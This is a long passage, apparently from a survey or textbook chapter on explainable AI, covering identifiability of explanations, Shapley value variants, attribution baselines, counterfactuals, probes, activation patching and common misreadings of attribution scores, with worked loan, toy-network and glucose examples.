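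| Income | Balance | Points | Model's decision | Rule: balance of $9,000 or more | Rule: income of $55,000 or more |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| $50,000 | $4,000 | 58 | Refuse | Refuse | Refuse |
| $70,000 | $9,000 | 88 | Approve | Approve | Approve |
| $55,000 | $14,000 | 83 | Approve | Approve | Approve |
| $40,000 | $15,000 | 70 | Refuse | Approve | Refuse |

The balance rule gets one of the four decisions wrong, so its risk is 0.25. No other minimum balance does better, so the residual risk, which is the lowest risk that any explanation in the class can reach, is also 0.25. A high residual risk means that the class itself is inadequate, so a better search within it won't help. Allowing rules about income solves the problem here, because a minimum income of $55,000 reproduces all four decisions and has a risk of zero.

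A risk of zero applies only to the queries used to measure it. With another $10,000 in her account, the first applicant would get her loan, but the income rule would still predict a refusal. If the queries had included changes to an applicant's balance, the income rule would have had a positive risk.

Many existing measures fit this form. For a probe, each query is which label goes with the activations from an ordinary input, the class is a set of simple classifiers, and the error is the probe's classification error. For a circuit, the class is the set of possible subnetworks, and a typical query is what the network outputs when the experimenter removes everything outside the circuit. No choice of the three parts is right for every purpose, and researchers could choose them to favour the explanation they prefer. But if researchers state their choices, readers can at least see, for instance,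 that the researchers considered only a few candidate explanations.

### Several explanations or several mechanisms

More than one explanation can have a risk of zero. In the loan example, the minimum income and the bank's actual points formula both reproduce all four decisions. Having several explanations that fit the same observations is called underspecification, and it mainly affects feature attribution, probes and sparse autoencoders.

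The main remedy in *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* is to restrict the class of allowed explanations, for example by preferring simple ones or limiting the size of a probe. This can leave a single explanation, but not necessarily a true one. A preference for simple rules would select the minimum-income rule, which is wrong about the applicant with the extra $10,000. Anyone who restricts explanations this way is making an assumption and should say so.

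Overdetermination is a different problem, in which the model itself contains several mechanisms that are each sufficient for the behaviour. The same paper illustrates it with a toy network whose input X is 0 or 1. Two components, A and B, each copy the input, and the network outputs 1 if either component is 1, so its output always equals X. Removing only A doesn't change the output, because B still carries the signal, and the same is true of removing only B. Testing one component at a time would therefore suggest that neither matters.

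This case is also a problem for circuit discovery. A standard test keeps the proposed circuit, sets everything outside it to zero and compares the output with the original. The circuit with only A, the circuit with only B and the circuit with both all pass perfectly. Preferring the smallest circuit still leaves a tie between A and B, which no general preference for simplicity can break because the two components are interchangeable.

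The remedy for overdetermination is to test the network further, usually with more targeted interventions. In this network, setting one component to 1 while the input is 0 is enough.

| Test | Full network | Circuit with only A | Circuit with only B | Circuit with both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Input 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Input 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Input 0, with A set to 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Input 0, with B set to 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |

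The circuit with only B treats A as irrelevant, so it wrongly predicts 0 when the experimenter sets A to 1. The circuit with only A fails in the same way when the experimenter sets B to 1. Only the circuit with both components gives the right output every time.

The toy network is easy to explain because its designers knew which interventions would distinguish the candidate explanations. In a large network, a second pathway may be active only in some contexts, and finding the right interventions is an open problem. Until someone finds them, the accurate answer is all the explanations that fit, such as "either pathway suffices", rather than one picked arbitrarily.

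Yavuz found a related ambiguity in three small language models. The questions took two steps, such as getting from the Eiffel Tower to France and then to its capital, Paris. Overwriting 12 selected neurons with their values from the first step alone usually made the model rank France, the intermediate answer, above Paris. Yavuz then tested all 4,096 subsets of the 12 neurons. For some of the questions where the full group had this effect, two subsets with no neuron in common could each produce it. This was true of three of ten such questions for one model, seven of ten for another and seven of eight for the third.

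Each of these subsets is enough to change an answer, but this doesn't show that the models contain duplicate mechanisms like A and B in the toy network, which are each enough to produce an answer. Still, a researcher who changes an answer by overwriting a few neurons can't assume that only those neurons would have worked.

### Is there one true explanation?

Researchers disagree about what an explanation is, and so about which estimands are worth pursuing. Bordt, Raidl and von Luxburg (2024), in *Rethinking Explainable Machine Learning as Applied Statistics*, argue that explanations are descriptive statistics of functions. Feature attributions summarise a complicated function in a few numbers, just as a mean summarises a large dataset in one. On this view, it is more useful to ask which specific questions we can use a statistic to answer than whether it is really an explanation.

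Bordt and colleagues say that a statistic has an interpretation when it makes an everyday idea precise and the link between the two is clear. Counterfactual explanations meet this standard because it is clear which questions they can answer. Feature attributions mostly don't meet it, since many methods are meant to show which features are important but often give very different answers, so they can't all be measuring the same thing. Bordt and colleagues contrast this with computability, where several independent definitions turned out to be equivalent, which is good evidence that they captured the intended idea.

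Authors who take a causal view object that a summary of inputs and outputs can't support claims about mechanisms. For example, a network with only component A would give the same output as the toy network for every input, so any statistic of the input-output function would be identical for both. Only examining their components could tell them apart. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) accordingly counts probes and heat maps as useful clues but not as mechanistic explanations, which have to hold when tested by interventions.

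The two positions disagree mostly about which statistics can support which claims. Bordt and colleagues extend their view to probes and sparse autoencoders, which summarise a network's activations. The effect of an ablation is also a number computed from the network. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* accepts the statistical view for questions about observed behaviour and requires interventions only for claims such as "this component implements this step".

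An intervention alone doesn't settle a claim about mechanism either. Lin and Liu (2026), in *Mechanistic Interpretability Must Disclose Identification Assumptions for Causal Claims*, list the assumptions behind common methods. Activation patching, for example, assumes that the chosen components cover every relevant pathway and that the patch doesn't switch on a normally dormant one. They cite an experiment in which Makelov and colleagues patched the direction in a network's activations thought to hold a certain feature. The behaviour changed as expected, but it changed in the same way when they activated a direction at right angles to it. Lin and Liu want authors to state such assumptions, test at least one and say how their conclusions would change if it failed.

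Some researchers prefer to judge an explanation by whether it helps with a practical task, and see less need for identifiability. Joshi and colleagues reply that success on one task may not carry over to the next. Edits to a model's stored facts can fail when someone rephrases the question, and probes can fail on new kinds of data. An analysis of identifiability can show which assumption to check before relying on the method elsewhere. The analysis is therefore worth doing when failure would have serious consequences, but it matters less for a quick exploration.

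Realists hold that a network carries out one particular algorithm, and they aim to find it rather than settle for a useful summary. Causal abstraction makes this idea precise. An algorithm describes a network if its variables correspond to parts of the network, and changing a variable has the same effect as changing the corresponding part. *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks* (2026) points out that partial or imperfect explanations are hard to assess this way, because the correspondence either holds or doesn't. Freiesleben and colleagues doubt that single parts of a network stand for anything in the world, and give the example of a unit in an image model that responds to cats' heads, car bodies and bees. Realists can answer that the meaningful parts may be combinations of units.

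Realism also depends on identifiability, because claiming to have found the true algorithm requires evidence that rules out the others. Joshi and colleagues suggest a weaker realism, in which the evidence establishes only what all the explanations that fit it have in common. They compare this to describing a shape in two coordinate systems, where the numbers differ but the geometry is the same.

Makou, Niu and colleagues (2026) found some support for this weaker form in *Many Circuits, One Mechanism*. They studied a copying task, in which a model sees a sequence such as A B C D, later sees A B C again and has to continue with D. They ran an automated search for circuits in five language models, using text fragments that were common or rare in the training data, and found 75. The circuits for common and rare fragments contained different connections, but so did circuits from repeated runs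 on the same kind of fragment. Connections found only with one kind of fragment also helped with the others. In all but the smallest model, the connections shared across most kinds of fragment alone recovered at least 99% of the circuits' performance.

These models seem to have one way of copying, which many different lists of connections can describe. That suits a realist who looks for a computation better than one who looks for a unique wiring diagram. When Makou and colleagues trained small models to use two separate rules, the same procedure did detect that the circuits differed in what they did, though it could still have missed differences between positions in the text or inside a single component. They recommend that anyone who needs a circuit to work with repeat the search and keep only the connections that appear in most runs.

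## Choosing a method

Most explanation methods compute only one kind of quantity, so writing down the question and its estimand rules out many of them. For example, the tennis racket team wants to know what share of rackets its detector misses when the player is removed from the image, and even an accurate heat map of important pixels can't show that.

Matching a method to a question is harder when the person asking doesn't know the methods. In *How to choose an Explainability Method?*, Vermeire, Laugel and colleagues (2021) point out that people describe their needs in the language of their work, while descriptions of methods concern algorithms. A single need can also depend on several technical properties. They suggest giving each method an "ID card" that lists facts such as the models it works on, then comparing the cards with the user's answers to a questionnaire about their needs. They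 offer no general rule for this comparison and expect an expert to make it for each project.

### From question to method

Liao and colleagues' guide links the nine categories of their question bank to methods in common software. Chen and colleagues sorted methods into eight clusters, which cover feature attribution, counterfactuals, approximation by a simpler model and the importance of training examples, each for one output or for the whole model. Neither guide covers the internal computation of neural networks, which Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) survey in *Understanding AI from the Inside*. The table combines all three sources and adds what each method needs.

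| Question | Method family | What it computes | Settings that change the answer | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Why this output? | Feature attribution | A score for each input feature, relative to a baseline | Baseline; treatment of related features; output chosen | Often hundreds of model runs per output |
| Why not another output, or how to get it? | Counterfactual search | The cheapest change that gives the other output | Cost of each change; features allowed to change | Many runs per case |
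| What could change without altering the output? | Local rules | Conditions under which the output stays the same | Range of inputs tested; exceptions allowed | Many runs per case |
| What if this input changed? | Direct test | The output for the changed input | Whether related inputs change too | One run per change |
| How does the model behave near this case? | Local surrogate | A simple model that imitates nearby outputs | Size of the neighbourhood; type of simple model | Hundreds of runs or more |
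| How does the model work overall? | Partial dependence or global surrogate | The average output at each value of a feature, or a simple model of the whole | Reference data; type of simple model | One run per record for each value tested |
| Which training cases mattered? | Training-data influence | The change in output if those cases were missing | Single cases or groups; retraining or approximation | High, especially with retraining |
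| How well does it work, what did it learn from, and what is it for? | Error rates and documentation | Performance by group; facts about data and intended use | Test cases; choice of groups | Low if records exist |
| Which part of the prompt led to this response? | Prompt edits | The change in how often the response occurs | Edits tried; number of repeats | About $1–2 per investigation |
| Do the activations contain this information? | Probe | Accuracy at reading the information | Layer; size of probe; examples | Labelled examples and brief training |
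| Which concepts are active here? | Sparse autoencoder, or a model that describes activations | Active features, or a description in words | Layer; number of features; how features get their labels | Expensive to train, cheap to reuse |
| Does this component affect the behaviour? | Ablation or activation patching | The change in output when its signal changes | Replacement signal; prompts; measure of output | One run per component and prompt |
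| Which components carry out the behaviour? | Circuit search | A subset of components that preserves the behaviour | The patching settings; size of circuit allowed | Many patching runs |

Running time depends heavily on the model. Running a bank's scoring rule a few hundred times takes a moment, but *Does Using Counterfactual Help LLMs Explain Textual Importance in Classification?* (2025) reports that common attribution and local surrogate methods need 100 to 1,000 calls to explain each classification by a large language model, and describes this as impractical.

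The table also covers only questions about a single output. An AI agent takes many actions in a row, so an explanation may need to show why it took a particular action at a particular point, given its memory, the documents it had retrieved and the tools it could use. *From Features to Actions* (2026) argues that attribution has to take this context into account, and that summaries across many runs don't show where a particular run went wrong.

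### Shapley values and a copied feature

Among attribution methods, the Shapley value has the most exact definition. For a model with d features, the score of feature i is

φᵢ = Σ [ |S|! (d − |S| − 1)! / d! ] × [ v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S) ]

The sum runs over every set S of the other features, and |S| is the number of features in the set. The value function v(S) is the expected output when only the features in S are known, so the second bracket is the change in expected output when feature i is also known. The first bracket is the share of all orders in which exactly the features in S come before i. The score is therefore the average of this change over all orders, as *MinShap* (2026) also presents it. Twenty features have more than a million subsets, so most software estimates the sum or uses the structure of a particular kind of model.

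The formula doesn't specify how to assign values to the unknown features. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (Sarpong and Commey, 2026) describes the main options. A marginal value function draws the unknown features from reference data regardless of the known ones, which breaks any correlation between the two groups. A conditional value function draws them only from cases that match the known features, which preserves the correlation.

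An example with two features shows the difference. Suppose that x1 is a fair coin flip, recorded as 0 or 1, and x2 is a perfect copy of it. The model is f = x1, so it ignores x2. For the input x1 = x2 = 1, the expected outputs are:

| Known features | Marginal (breaks the correlation) | Conditional (keeps the correlation) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| x1 only | 1 | 1 |
| x2 only | 0.5 | 1 |
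| Both | 1 | 1 |

The two columns differ only when x2 alone is known. Under the marginal version, x1 could still be 0 or 1. Under the conditional version, x1 must be 1 because x2 is its copy. Each feature can come first or second, so its score is the average of two additions:

- Marginal: x1 gets ½ × [(1 − 0.5) + (1 − 0.5)] = 0.5, and x2 gets ½ × [(0.5 − 0.5) + (1 − 1)] = 0.
- Conditional: x1 gets ½ × [(1 − 0.5) + (1 − 1)] = 0.25, and x2 gets ½ × [(1 − 0.5) + (1 − 1)] = 0.25.

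Both pairs add up to 0.5, the difference between the output of 1 and the average output of 0.5. The marginal scores measure whether the model uses x2, and it does not. Knowing x2 is still enough to predict the output exactly, and the conditional scores measure that kind of information.

*Manifold Restricted Interventional Shapley Values* (2023) works through nearly the same example and concludes that conditional scores can mislead because they credit a feature that the model ignores. This objection is fair if the reader wants to know how the model works, but conditional scores have the advantage of depending only on the model's outputs for inputs that can occur. Suppose training had produced the model f = x1 + 10(x1 − x2). Since x1 always equals x2, its outputs are the same as before for every input that can occur. The conditional scores stay at 0.25 each, but the marginal scores become 5.5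 for x1 and −5 for x2. These marginal scores describe the formula correctly, but they are large only because the calculation uses pairs that never occur, such as x1 = 1 and x2 = 0.

*Problems with Shapley-value-based explanations as feature importance measures* (2020) describes the dispute as one about indirect influence. An auditor may suspect that a lender's model uses postcode as a stand-in for applicants' ethnicity, which the model is not given. Someone who counts this as influence will want a score that can assign importance to ethnicity, but someone who wants to know what the program computes will not.

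*True to the Model or True to the Data?* (Chen, Janizek and colleagues, 2020) concludes that the choice depends on the application. The marginal version suits the paper's credit example, where the aim is to explain a lender's model. The conditional version suits its biology example, where the aim is to find out which features relate to a biological outcome. This fits the earlier distinction between auditing a model and learning about the world.

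Marginal scores are much simpler to estimate, according to *Algorithms to estimate Shapley value feature attributions* (2022), whereas conditional scores require a second model of how the features relate to one another. *Semiparametric Inference for Conditional Shapley Feature Importance* (2026) notes that recent releases of TreeSHAP, a widely used program for models built from decision trees, use the marginal version by default. Users who accept the default may therefore not realise that their scores measure whether the model uses a feature.

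### Choosing the baseline

Sarpong and Commey list the usual baselines for an attribution: an input of all zeros, the average input, a sample of training cases, and a reference made for the type of data, such as a blurred copy of a photograph.

The average input may behave unlike the group it summarises, so it isn't always a neutral choice. The bank approves two of the four loan applicants whose decisions tested the balance rule. The four applicants' average income is $53,750 and their average balance is $10,500. Those figures earn 74.75 points, so the bank would refuse an applicant who had exactly them. Suppose an approval counts as 1 and a refusal as 0. When the applicant with 58 points is compared with the average input, her income and balance both get a score of 0, because the bank refuses both and there is no difference to explain. When she is compared with the four applicants themselves,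 using the marginal version, her income gets −0.125 and her balance −0.375. These scores add up to −0.5, the drop from a 50% approval rate to a refusal.

The attribution also depends on whether the bank analyses the points or the decision. Compared with an applicant who has an income of $70,000 and a balance of $9,000, she loses 20 points for income and 10 for balance. If the bank analyses the decision, income gets −1 and balance gets 0, because the bank would refuse her at either balance with her current income and approve her at either balance with the higher income. A letter to her could therefore truthfully call her balance either half as important as her income or completely unimportant.

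A baseline can even make a feature invisible. Integrated Gradients, an attribution method common for images, gives each pixel the score

(xᵢ − x′ᵢ) × the average slope of the output along the straight line from the baseline x′ to the input x

With an all-black baseline, a black pixel has xᵢ = x′ᵢ and always scores zero. The method would then assign no importance to a black tyre, even if the model recognised the car by its tyres. A blurred baseline avoids this problem, but the scores then measure the effect of detail instead of brightness.

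The baseline should match the alternative in the written question. If an applicant asks why she failed when others succeeded, the baseline is successful applicants. When the question allows several reasonable baselines, it is worth calculating the scores for each and reporting whether the ranking changes.

### Other methods for inputs and outputs

To find a counterfactual for an input x, Wachter and colleagues search for the new input x′ that minimises

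λ × (f(x′) − y′)² + d(x, x′)

The first term measures how far the new output is from the target y′, and d is the cost of the change. λ sets the weight on reaching the target, and the search raises it until the output is close enough. The recommended change depends on the cost function. The refused applicant needs 20 more points. If d counts each extra $1,000 equally, whether in income or savings, the lowest-cost change is $10,000 more in her account. If d counts each $1,000 of savings three times as heavily as $1,000 of income, it is $20,000 more income. If d is the sum of the squared changes, it is $4,000 more income and $8,000 more in the account.

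The best-known local surrogate method, LIME, generates variations z of the input, runs the model on them, and chooses the simple model g that minimises

Σ π(z) × (f(z) − g(z))² + Ω(g)

Here π(z) gives nearby variations more weight, and Ω(g) penalises complexity. If the variations change the applicant's income and balance by up to $5,000 each, the bank refuses all of them, since the best reaches only 73 points. The surrogate then always predicts "refuse" and gives no weight to either feature. A wider neighbourhood would include approvals, so the surrogate would give weight to both. In Chen and colleagues' tennis racket example, the team rejects this whole family of methods because a simple model is unlikely to stay accurate as the pixels of a photograph vary.

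Partial dependence describes one feature across many cases. To calculate it for a value t of feature j, an analyst sets that feature to t in every record, leaves the rest alone and averages the outputs:

PDⱼ(t) = (1/n) Σ f(t, other features of record i)

With the balance of all four loan applicants set to $4,000, the model approves one of them, and with it set to $14,000, the model approves three. This calculation, called partial dependence, breaks correlations between features, as marginal Shapley values do. Laura wanted an association, so she averaged only over pupils with the grade in question. Partial dependence can also hide opposite effects that cancel out. Individual conditional expectation plots reveal them by showing a separate curve for each record.

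The exact way to measure training-data influence is to train the model again without a case and take the difference between the two outputs. Because that is expensive, influence functions estimate the effect on the model's error instead:

change in error on the test case ≈ (1/n) × g(test)ᵀ H⁻¹ g(z)

In this formula, g is the direction in which each case would push the model's parameters, H describes how sharply the total error curves around the parameters' current values, and n is the number of training cases. The result depends on whether the analyst removes cases one at a time or together. If the bank's records contain 20 nearly identical defaults by customers with small balances, removing one changes little because 19 remain, but removing all 20 might change how many points the model assigns to a balance.

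### Methods for internal computation

A probe's result is its accuracy, the share of new examples whose label it predicts correctly from the activations. That figure needs a baseline for comparison, because if 80% of the sentences are positive, a probe that always predicts "positive" scores 80% without using the activations. A large probe can also learn the task itself, so a high score may be due more to the probe than to the network.

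Activation patching compares two runs of the network, one on an ordinary prompt and one on an altered prompt. The researcher copies one component's signal from the ordinary run into the altered run, and calculates

effect = (patched output − altered output) / (ordinary output − altered output)

Suppose a language model scores "Paris" 4 units above "Rome" when asked for the capital of France, and 2 units below it when asked for the capital of Italy. If copying one component's signal from the France run into the Italy run puts "Paris" 1 unit above "Rome", the score difference has moved 3 of the 6 units between the two runs, so the effect is 50%.

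The direction of copying can change the result completely. In the toy network where either A or B is enough, copying A from a run with input 1 into a run with input 0 has an effect of 100%, but copying it the other way has no effect. The first direction tests whether A is enough, and the second tests whether A is necessary.

Other tools translate activations into a form people can read. A sparse autoencoder breaks activations into features, which a person or a language model then has to label. Newer tools include activation oracles, which are language models trained to answer questions about another model's activations, and natural-language autoencoders, which describe an activation in a few words.

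These tools show what is active, which may not help identify what caused a response. In *Would this change your answer?*, Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026) investigated unexpected behaviour in language models by editing prompts and sampling new responses. One model, Gemma-3-27B, misstated the range of a short programming function in 26 of 30 responses. The function's parameters were called "max" and "min", which suggested a range that the arithmetic didn't produce. After the investigators renamed them "a" and "b", the model made the mistake in one of 30 responses.

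Karvonen and colleagues then asked an AI agent to predict whether such edits would change a behaviour. The agent predicted no better with a sparse autoencoder, an activation oracle or a natural-language autoencoder than with the transcript alone. The tools' output usually included both the relevant part of the prompt and the behaviour, but hardly ever a connection between them. Output from natural-language autoencoders included a causal link for only 0.6% of the edits that did change the behaviour. The experiment excluded activation patching because an agent that could intervene might run the test instead of predicting its result. The same kinds of tools have helped agents find behaviours that researchers planted in a model, so they may be better for finding something hidden than for explaining a particular response. Someone who can rerun the model can answer the causal question directly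 by editing the prompt.

### Questions with two parts

Some questions require two methods because answering them takes two quantities. The hospital team used feature importance to tell clinicians why a patient was at risk, and a counterfactual method to suggest how to reduce the risk. An attribution method such as feature importance could not have done both, as Bilodeau and colleagues proved for common methods of this kind.

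The question "Does the network recognise sarcasm and act on it?" also has two parts. Researchers can answer the first with a probe and the second with patching.

Two methods can also work at different scales. *Interpretable and Explainable Surrogate Modeling for Simulations* (Palar, Saves and colleagues, 2026) describes how engineers begin with a global analysis to find the most influential design variables and check that the model respects basic physics. They then use local attribution on the designs that matter most, such as one that fails.

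In all these cases, each method addresses a different part of the question, and the report should label each result with the part it addresses. When two methods compute different things, a difference between their results isn't necessarily an error. For example, the copied feature's scores of 0 and 0.25 are both correct.

### Using an interpretable model instead

The bank's points rule needs no attribution method, because it shows how many points each $1,000 is worth. The computer scientist Cynthia Rudin argued in 2019 that organisations should use interpretable models for high-stakes decisions instead of explaining opaque ones. An explanation that agreed with the model on every input would be equivalent to the model, so a simpler explanation must be wrong for some inputs, and its reader may not know which. Rudin also argued that interpretable models are often about as accurate as complex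 ones when the inputs are meaningful features, such as income or medical history.

A team can test that last claim on its own data by training both kinds of model and comparing their errors. The test is useful only if the interpretable model is a strong one. Laura's straight line did much worse than her neural network, but it used only the Portuguese grade while the network used every attribute. An additive model, which draws a separate curve for each feature and adds up the results, would be a fairer comparison. The pneumonia model is largely of this kind, and its curves exposed the error about asthma.

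People can misread a model even when it is simple enough to read. In *Can Conversational XAI Improve User Performance?*, Kruschel, Rosenberger and colleagues (2026) gave 42 people an additive model of bicycle rentals, deliberately trained on too little data so that some of its curves were implausible. One, for example, showed demand rising in high winds. After practising with the curves and getting feedback, participants made predictions that were off by 99 rentals on average, compared with 121 for the model. But they correctly answered only about 48% of questions about the model's behaviour (guessing would give 20%) and located its errors 33% of the time (guessing would give 17%). Everyone saw the curves, so the study can't show how much of the improvement came from them and how much from common sense about cycling.

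The main reply to Rudin is that many current systems have no interpretable version. No list of rules can hold a conversation or write software as a large language model does. Barez and colleagues review attempts to make networks more readable through training, for example by limiting how many features or connections they use, but the language models most people use aren't trained this way. Many people who need an explanation also have no say in the choice of model. An outside auditor, for example, has to examine the system a company uses. Even the hospital team started with a neural network already selected for its accuracy, so the team could use only post hoc methods.

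Liao and colleagues recommend considering explainability early, when users' questions can still influence the choice of model, even if this means choosing a less accurate one. For decisions about loans or hospital admissions, where the inputs are a table of meaningful features, teams should start with an interpretable model. A team that prefers an opaque model should be able to show what it gains by using it.

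### The selection problem and automatic routing

Users of explanation tools express their uncertainty in ordinary language, but the tools require them to choose a technique. Vlases and Morrison (2026) call this the selection problem in *Addressing the Selection Problem in Explainable AI*. For example, an applicant turned down by a bank asks why, and the software offers her a menu of techniques, such as Shapley values.

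They define the selection problem formally. Let E be the set of available techniques and ω the user's situation, which consists of the input, the output and the gap in the user's understanding, including why the user wants to fill it. Only some of these techniques, the subset E\*(ω), would fill that gap. The selection problem occurs when the user chooses a technique ê outside this subset (ê ∉ E\*(ω)). If the applicant wants to know how to qualify next time, a counterfactual may belong to E\*(ω), but she could easily choose "feature importance" because it sounds relevant.

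Vlases and Morrison propose software that would take a question in ordinary language and choose a suitable technique. In their design, which they illustrate with medical images, a language model classifies the user's question and passes it to one of four specialised agents. Users who know which technique they want can still select it themselves. Vlases and Morrison do not test the design, but suggest comparing it with an interface that offers the same techniques without routing the user's question.

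Such a router may have to ask people what they intend to do with the answer, because they can use the same words for different purposes. It would also have to choose the right settings within a family of methods, since "Does the model use x2?" and "does x2 carry information about the output?" both lead to Shapley values, but with different settings. For some questions, such as who is responsible for the decision, E\*(ω) is empty, and the router should report this instead of offering the nearest technique.

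Researchers tested related systems in 2026, with mixed results. In the bicycle study, half the participants could question an assistant based on a language model, and the rest had a fixed list of questions and answers. Kruschel and colleagues found no difference in performance between the groups. However, participants made only modest use of either form of help, and a sample of 42 could miss a small effect.

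Xuan, Sokol and Hettiachchi (2026), in *Explanation Navigator*, built a router much like the one Vlases and Morrison describe. A language model interprets the question and selects a method, and ordinary software then runs that method on the model being explained, so the language model doesn't make up the numbers. In interviews with nine people, the router made the right information easier to find, but often didn't correct misreadings of an earlier explanation. A revised version first tells users when the current explanation can't answer their question, then provides one that can. In an online study with 316 participants, this version made people better at recognising conclusions that an explanation didn't support.

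A suitable tool also doesn't ensure that the final answer is true of the model. *Towards Faithful Agentic XAI* (Kim, Mun and colleagues, 2026) tested agents that explained how three AI players behaved in a survival game. An evaluator used each explanation to predict what the player would do after a change to the game, then ran the player to check the predictions.

| System | Share of predictions that came true |
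|---|---|
| Language model without explanation tools | 0.14 |
| Agent that plans, chooses tools and writes an answer | 0.17 |
| The same agent, asked to reflect on its answer and rewrite it | 0.18 |
| Dashboard that shows the tools' output directly | 0.20 |
| Agent that tests its claims on the player before answering | 0.46 |

Selecting tools and writing up their results was no better than showing the output directly. Testing specific claims produced the improvement. For example, to test a draft's claim that the player made a pickaxe because it wanted iron, the agent could remove the iron from the game and see whether the player still made one. This checking raised the average number of tokens (word fragments) used per question from about 15,000 to about 39,000.

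The scores measure the finished explanation, so they don't show how often the agent chose a suitable tool. They also come from an automatic evaluator, and Kim and colleagues didn't test whether people could predict the players' behaviour any better. Evidence from a different task suggests that agents can fail to benefit from a good tool. *AuditBench* (2026) gave agents language models with hidden behaviours to uncover, and found that the agents didn't always successfully use the relevant evidence their tools brought up.

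## When the answer belongs to a different question

A method can compute a quantity correctly and still leave the question unanswered, because someone interprets the result as a different quantity. Rerunning the method won't reveal the mismatch, since it gives the same number each time. A case where the computed quantity differs from the one wanted will reveal it, and a very small model often provides such a case.

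### Reading a score as the effect of a change

Suppose a model takes one input, x, and outputs f(x) = 4x − x². The input is 3 and the baseline is 0.

| x | 0 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Output | 0 | 4 | 3 | 0 |

SHAP and Integrated Gradients both give x an attribution of f(3) − f(0) = +3, because x is the only feature. This score correctly compares the output at 3 with the output at 0, but it doesn't show whether raising x from 3 would increase the output. The output peaks at x = 2 and then falls, so raising x to 4 drops the output from 3 to 0, while lowering x to 2 lifts it to 4.

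A score of zero can mislead in the same way. At x = 4 the attribution is 0, because f(4) = f(0), but lowering x to 3 raises the output by 3. The refused loan applicant's balance also scored 0 when the bank compared her with an applicant who had a higher income and balance, but another $10,000 in the account would get her the loan.

*Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues, 2022) proves that this problem is general. The theorem covers complete, linear methods such as SHAP and Integrated Gradients. A method is complete if its scores add up to the difference between the model's output and the model's average output over the baseline. It is linear if, whenever the model is a sum of functions that each take one feature, each feature gets the same score as it would if its function were the whole model.

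The theorem also requires that the baseline include values outside the range of changes in question, and that the class of possible models be rich enough. The class must contain models that behave near the input in either of the ways the user wants to tell apart, and that are piecewise linear elsewhere. Neural networks of reasonable size meet this second condition.

Suppose a user wants to know whether the output rises or falls as a feature increases, and has only the feature's score to go on. Any rule for deciding then satisfies

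specificity ≤ 1 − sensitivity

Here sensitivity is the rule's lowest probability of recognising a falling model, and specificity is its lowest probability of recognising a rising one. The two can add up to at most 1, which a coin toss already achieves. So if a rule recognises every falling model at least 80% of the time, it also classifies some rising model as falling at least 80% of the time.

The proof relies on the fact that a rich model can change far from the input without changing near it. A network could match 4x − x² between 2 and 4 but output 10 at zero. Its score at x = 3 would then be 3 − 10 = −7, although nothing near 3 has changed. The model f(x) = x has the same score at x = 3 as 4x − x², which is +3, but its output rises with x there instead of falling.

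As a result, the score alone isn't enough for recourse, which is advice on how to get a different outcome, because it can't show whether to raise or lower a feature. A score near zero also doesn't establish that a diagnostic model ignores a spurious feature, such as a watermark on an X-ray. Bilodeau and colleagues cite a study of cancer trials that took Shapley values near zero to mean that certain eligibility rules had no effect on a measure of patients' survival.

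The theorem describes the worst case in a class of models, so the methods could work better on trained networks. Bilodeau and colleagues tested this on eight datasets, training ten networks on each. They varied one feature at a time by up to 10% of its range and compared the effect on the output with the feature's score. SHAP and Integrated Gradients did little better than guessing in almost every experiment. Methods that use only the model's behaviour near the input, such as its slope, sometimes did much better on tabular data, but every method was close to guessing on images.

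In a linear model, the scores do give the right direction, which is why the applicant's 20 lost points for income match the 20 points that another $20,000 would add. The slope is reliable for small enough changes. At x = 3, the slope of 4x − x² is −2, so a small increase in x lowers the output. Larger changes can be checked by running the model on them. One run is enough to test one specific change, but a search over many features takes many runs. Bilodeau and colleagues consider ten watermark pixels and ask whether changing them by 5% can move the output by more than 1%. For models whose output can't change faster than their input, about 20,000 runs give a better than 90% chance of detecting such an effect, with no false alarms.

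You can usually spot this mismatch in a report's wording. Phrases such as "raising", "would improve" or "has no effect" need to be supported by a model run rather than a score relative to a baseline.

### Reading a score as a cause in the world

Sarpong and Commey list three kinds of statement that they have found in published applied papers:

- a feature caused the prediction
- one more unit of the feature would change the prediction by the amount of its score
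- one feature matters more than another for the underlying phenomenon.

No standard attribution method supports any of them without strong further assumptions. The 4x − x² model is a counterexample to the statement about units, because the score is +3 but one more unit changes the output by −3. A researcher can check claims about a prediction by running the model, but not claims about the underlying phenomenon, because the runs show only what the model does.

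Martin and Haufe (2026), in *cc-Shapley*, show how far apart the two can be. In their invented example, a doctor tests a patient's blood glucose for signs of diabetes, but the patient has ignored the instruction to skip breakfast. The reading follows the formula

glucose = 85 + 0.4 × carbohydrates eaten + 40 if the patient has diabetes + random noise

Fifteen per cent of patients have diabetes. Carbohydrate intake averages 60, with a standard deviation of 25, and has no connection with diabetes. The noise has a standard deviation of 10. For a patient with a reading of 129, these figures imply the following:

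| Carbohydrates eaten | Average reading without diabetes | Average reading with diabetes | Probability of diabetes | Shapley value of carbohydrates |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 89 | 129 | 99.8% | +0.42 |
| 60 | 109 | 149 | 15% | 0 |
| 110 | 129 | 169 | Below 0.01% | −0.075 |

The Shapley value averages what carbohydrates add to the probability of diabetes when nothing else is known and what they add once the reading is known. On their own, they add nothing. A reading of 129 alone gives a probability of 15%, and learning that the patient ate 110 cuts it almost to zero. The score is therefore ½ × 0 + ½ × (0 − 0.15) = −0.075.

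A large breakfast accounts for a high glucose reading, so diabetes is no longer needed to explain it. A chart of these scores would therefore show large breakfasts counting against diabetes, and a reader might wrongly conclude that they protect people from it. Statisticians call a feature like breakfast size a suppressor. The glucose reading is a collider, a variable with two separate causes, and learning its value makes each cause informative about the other.

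The score still correctly describes a good model, which should take breakfast into account. An auditor who mistook the negative score for a fault and removed the feature would make the predictions worse.

A warning sign is a feature that has no relationship with the outcome by itself but gets a large score when it is scored together with other features. Scoring each feature alone would avoid the problem, but it would also hide real joint effects. For example, if an event happens when exactly one of two coins lands heads, the coins predict it perfectly together but not at all individually. Scoring features alone also wouldn't have exposed the misleading link between asthma and survival in the pneumonia records, because that link doesn't depend on a collider.

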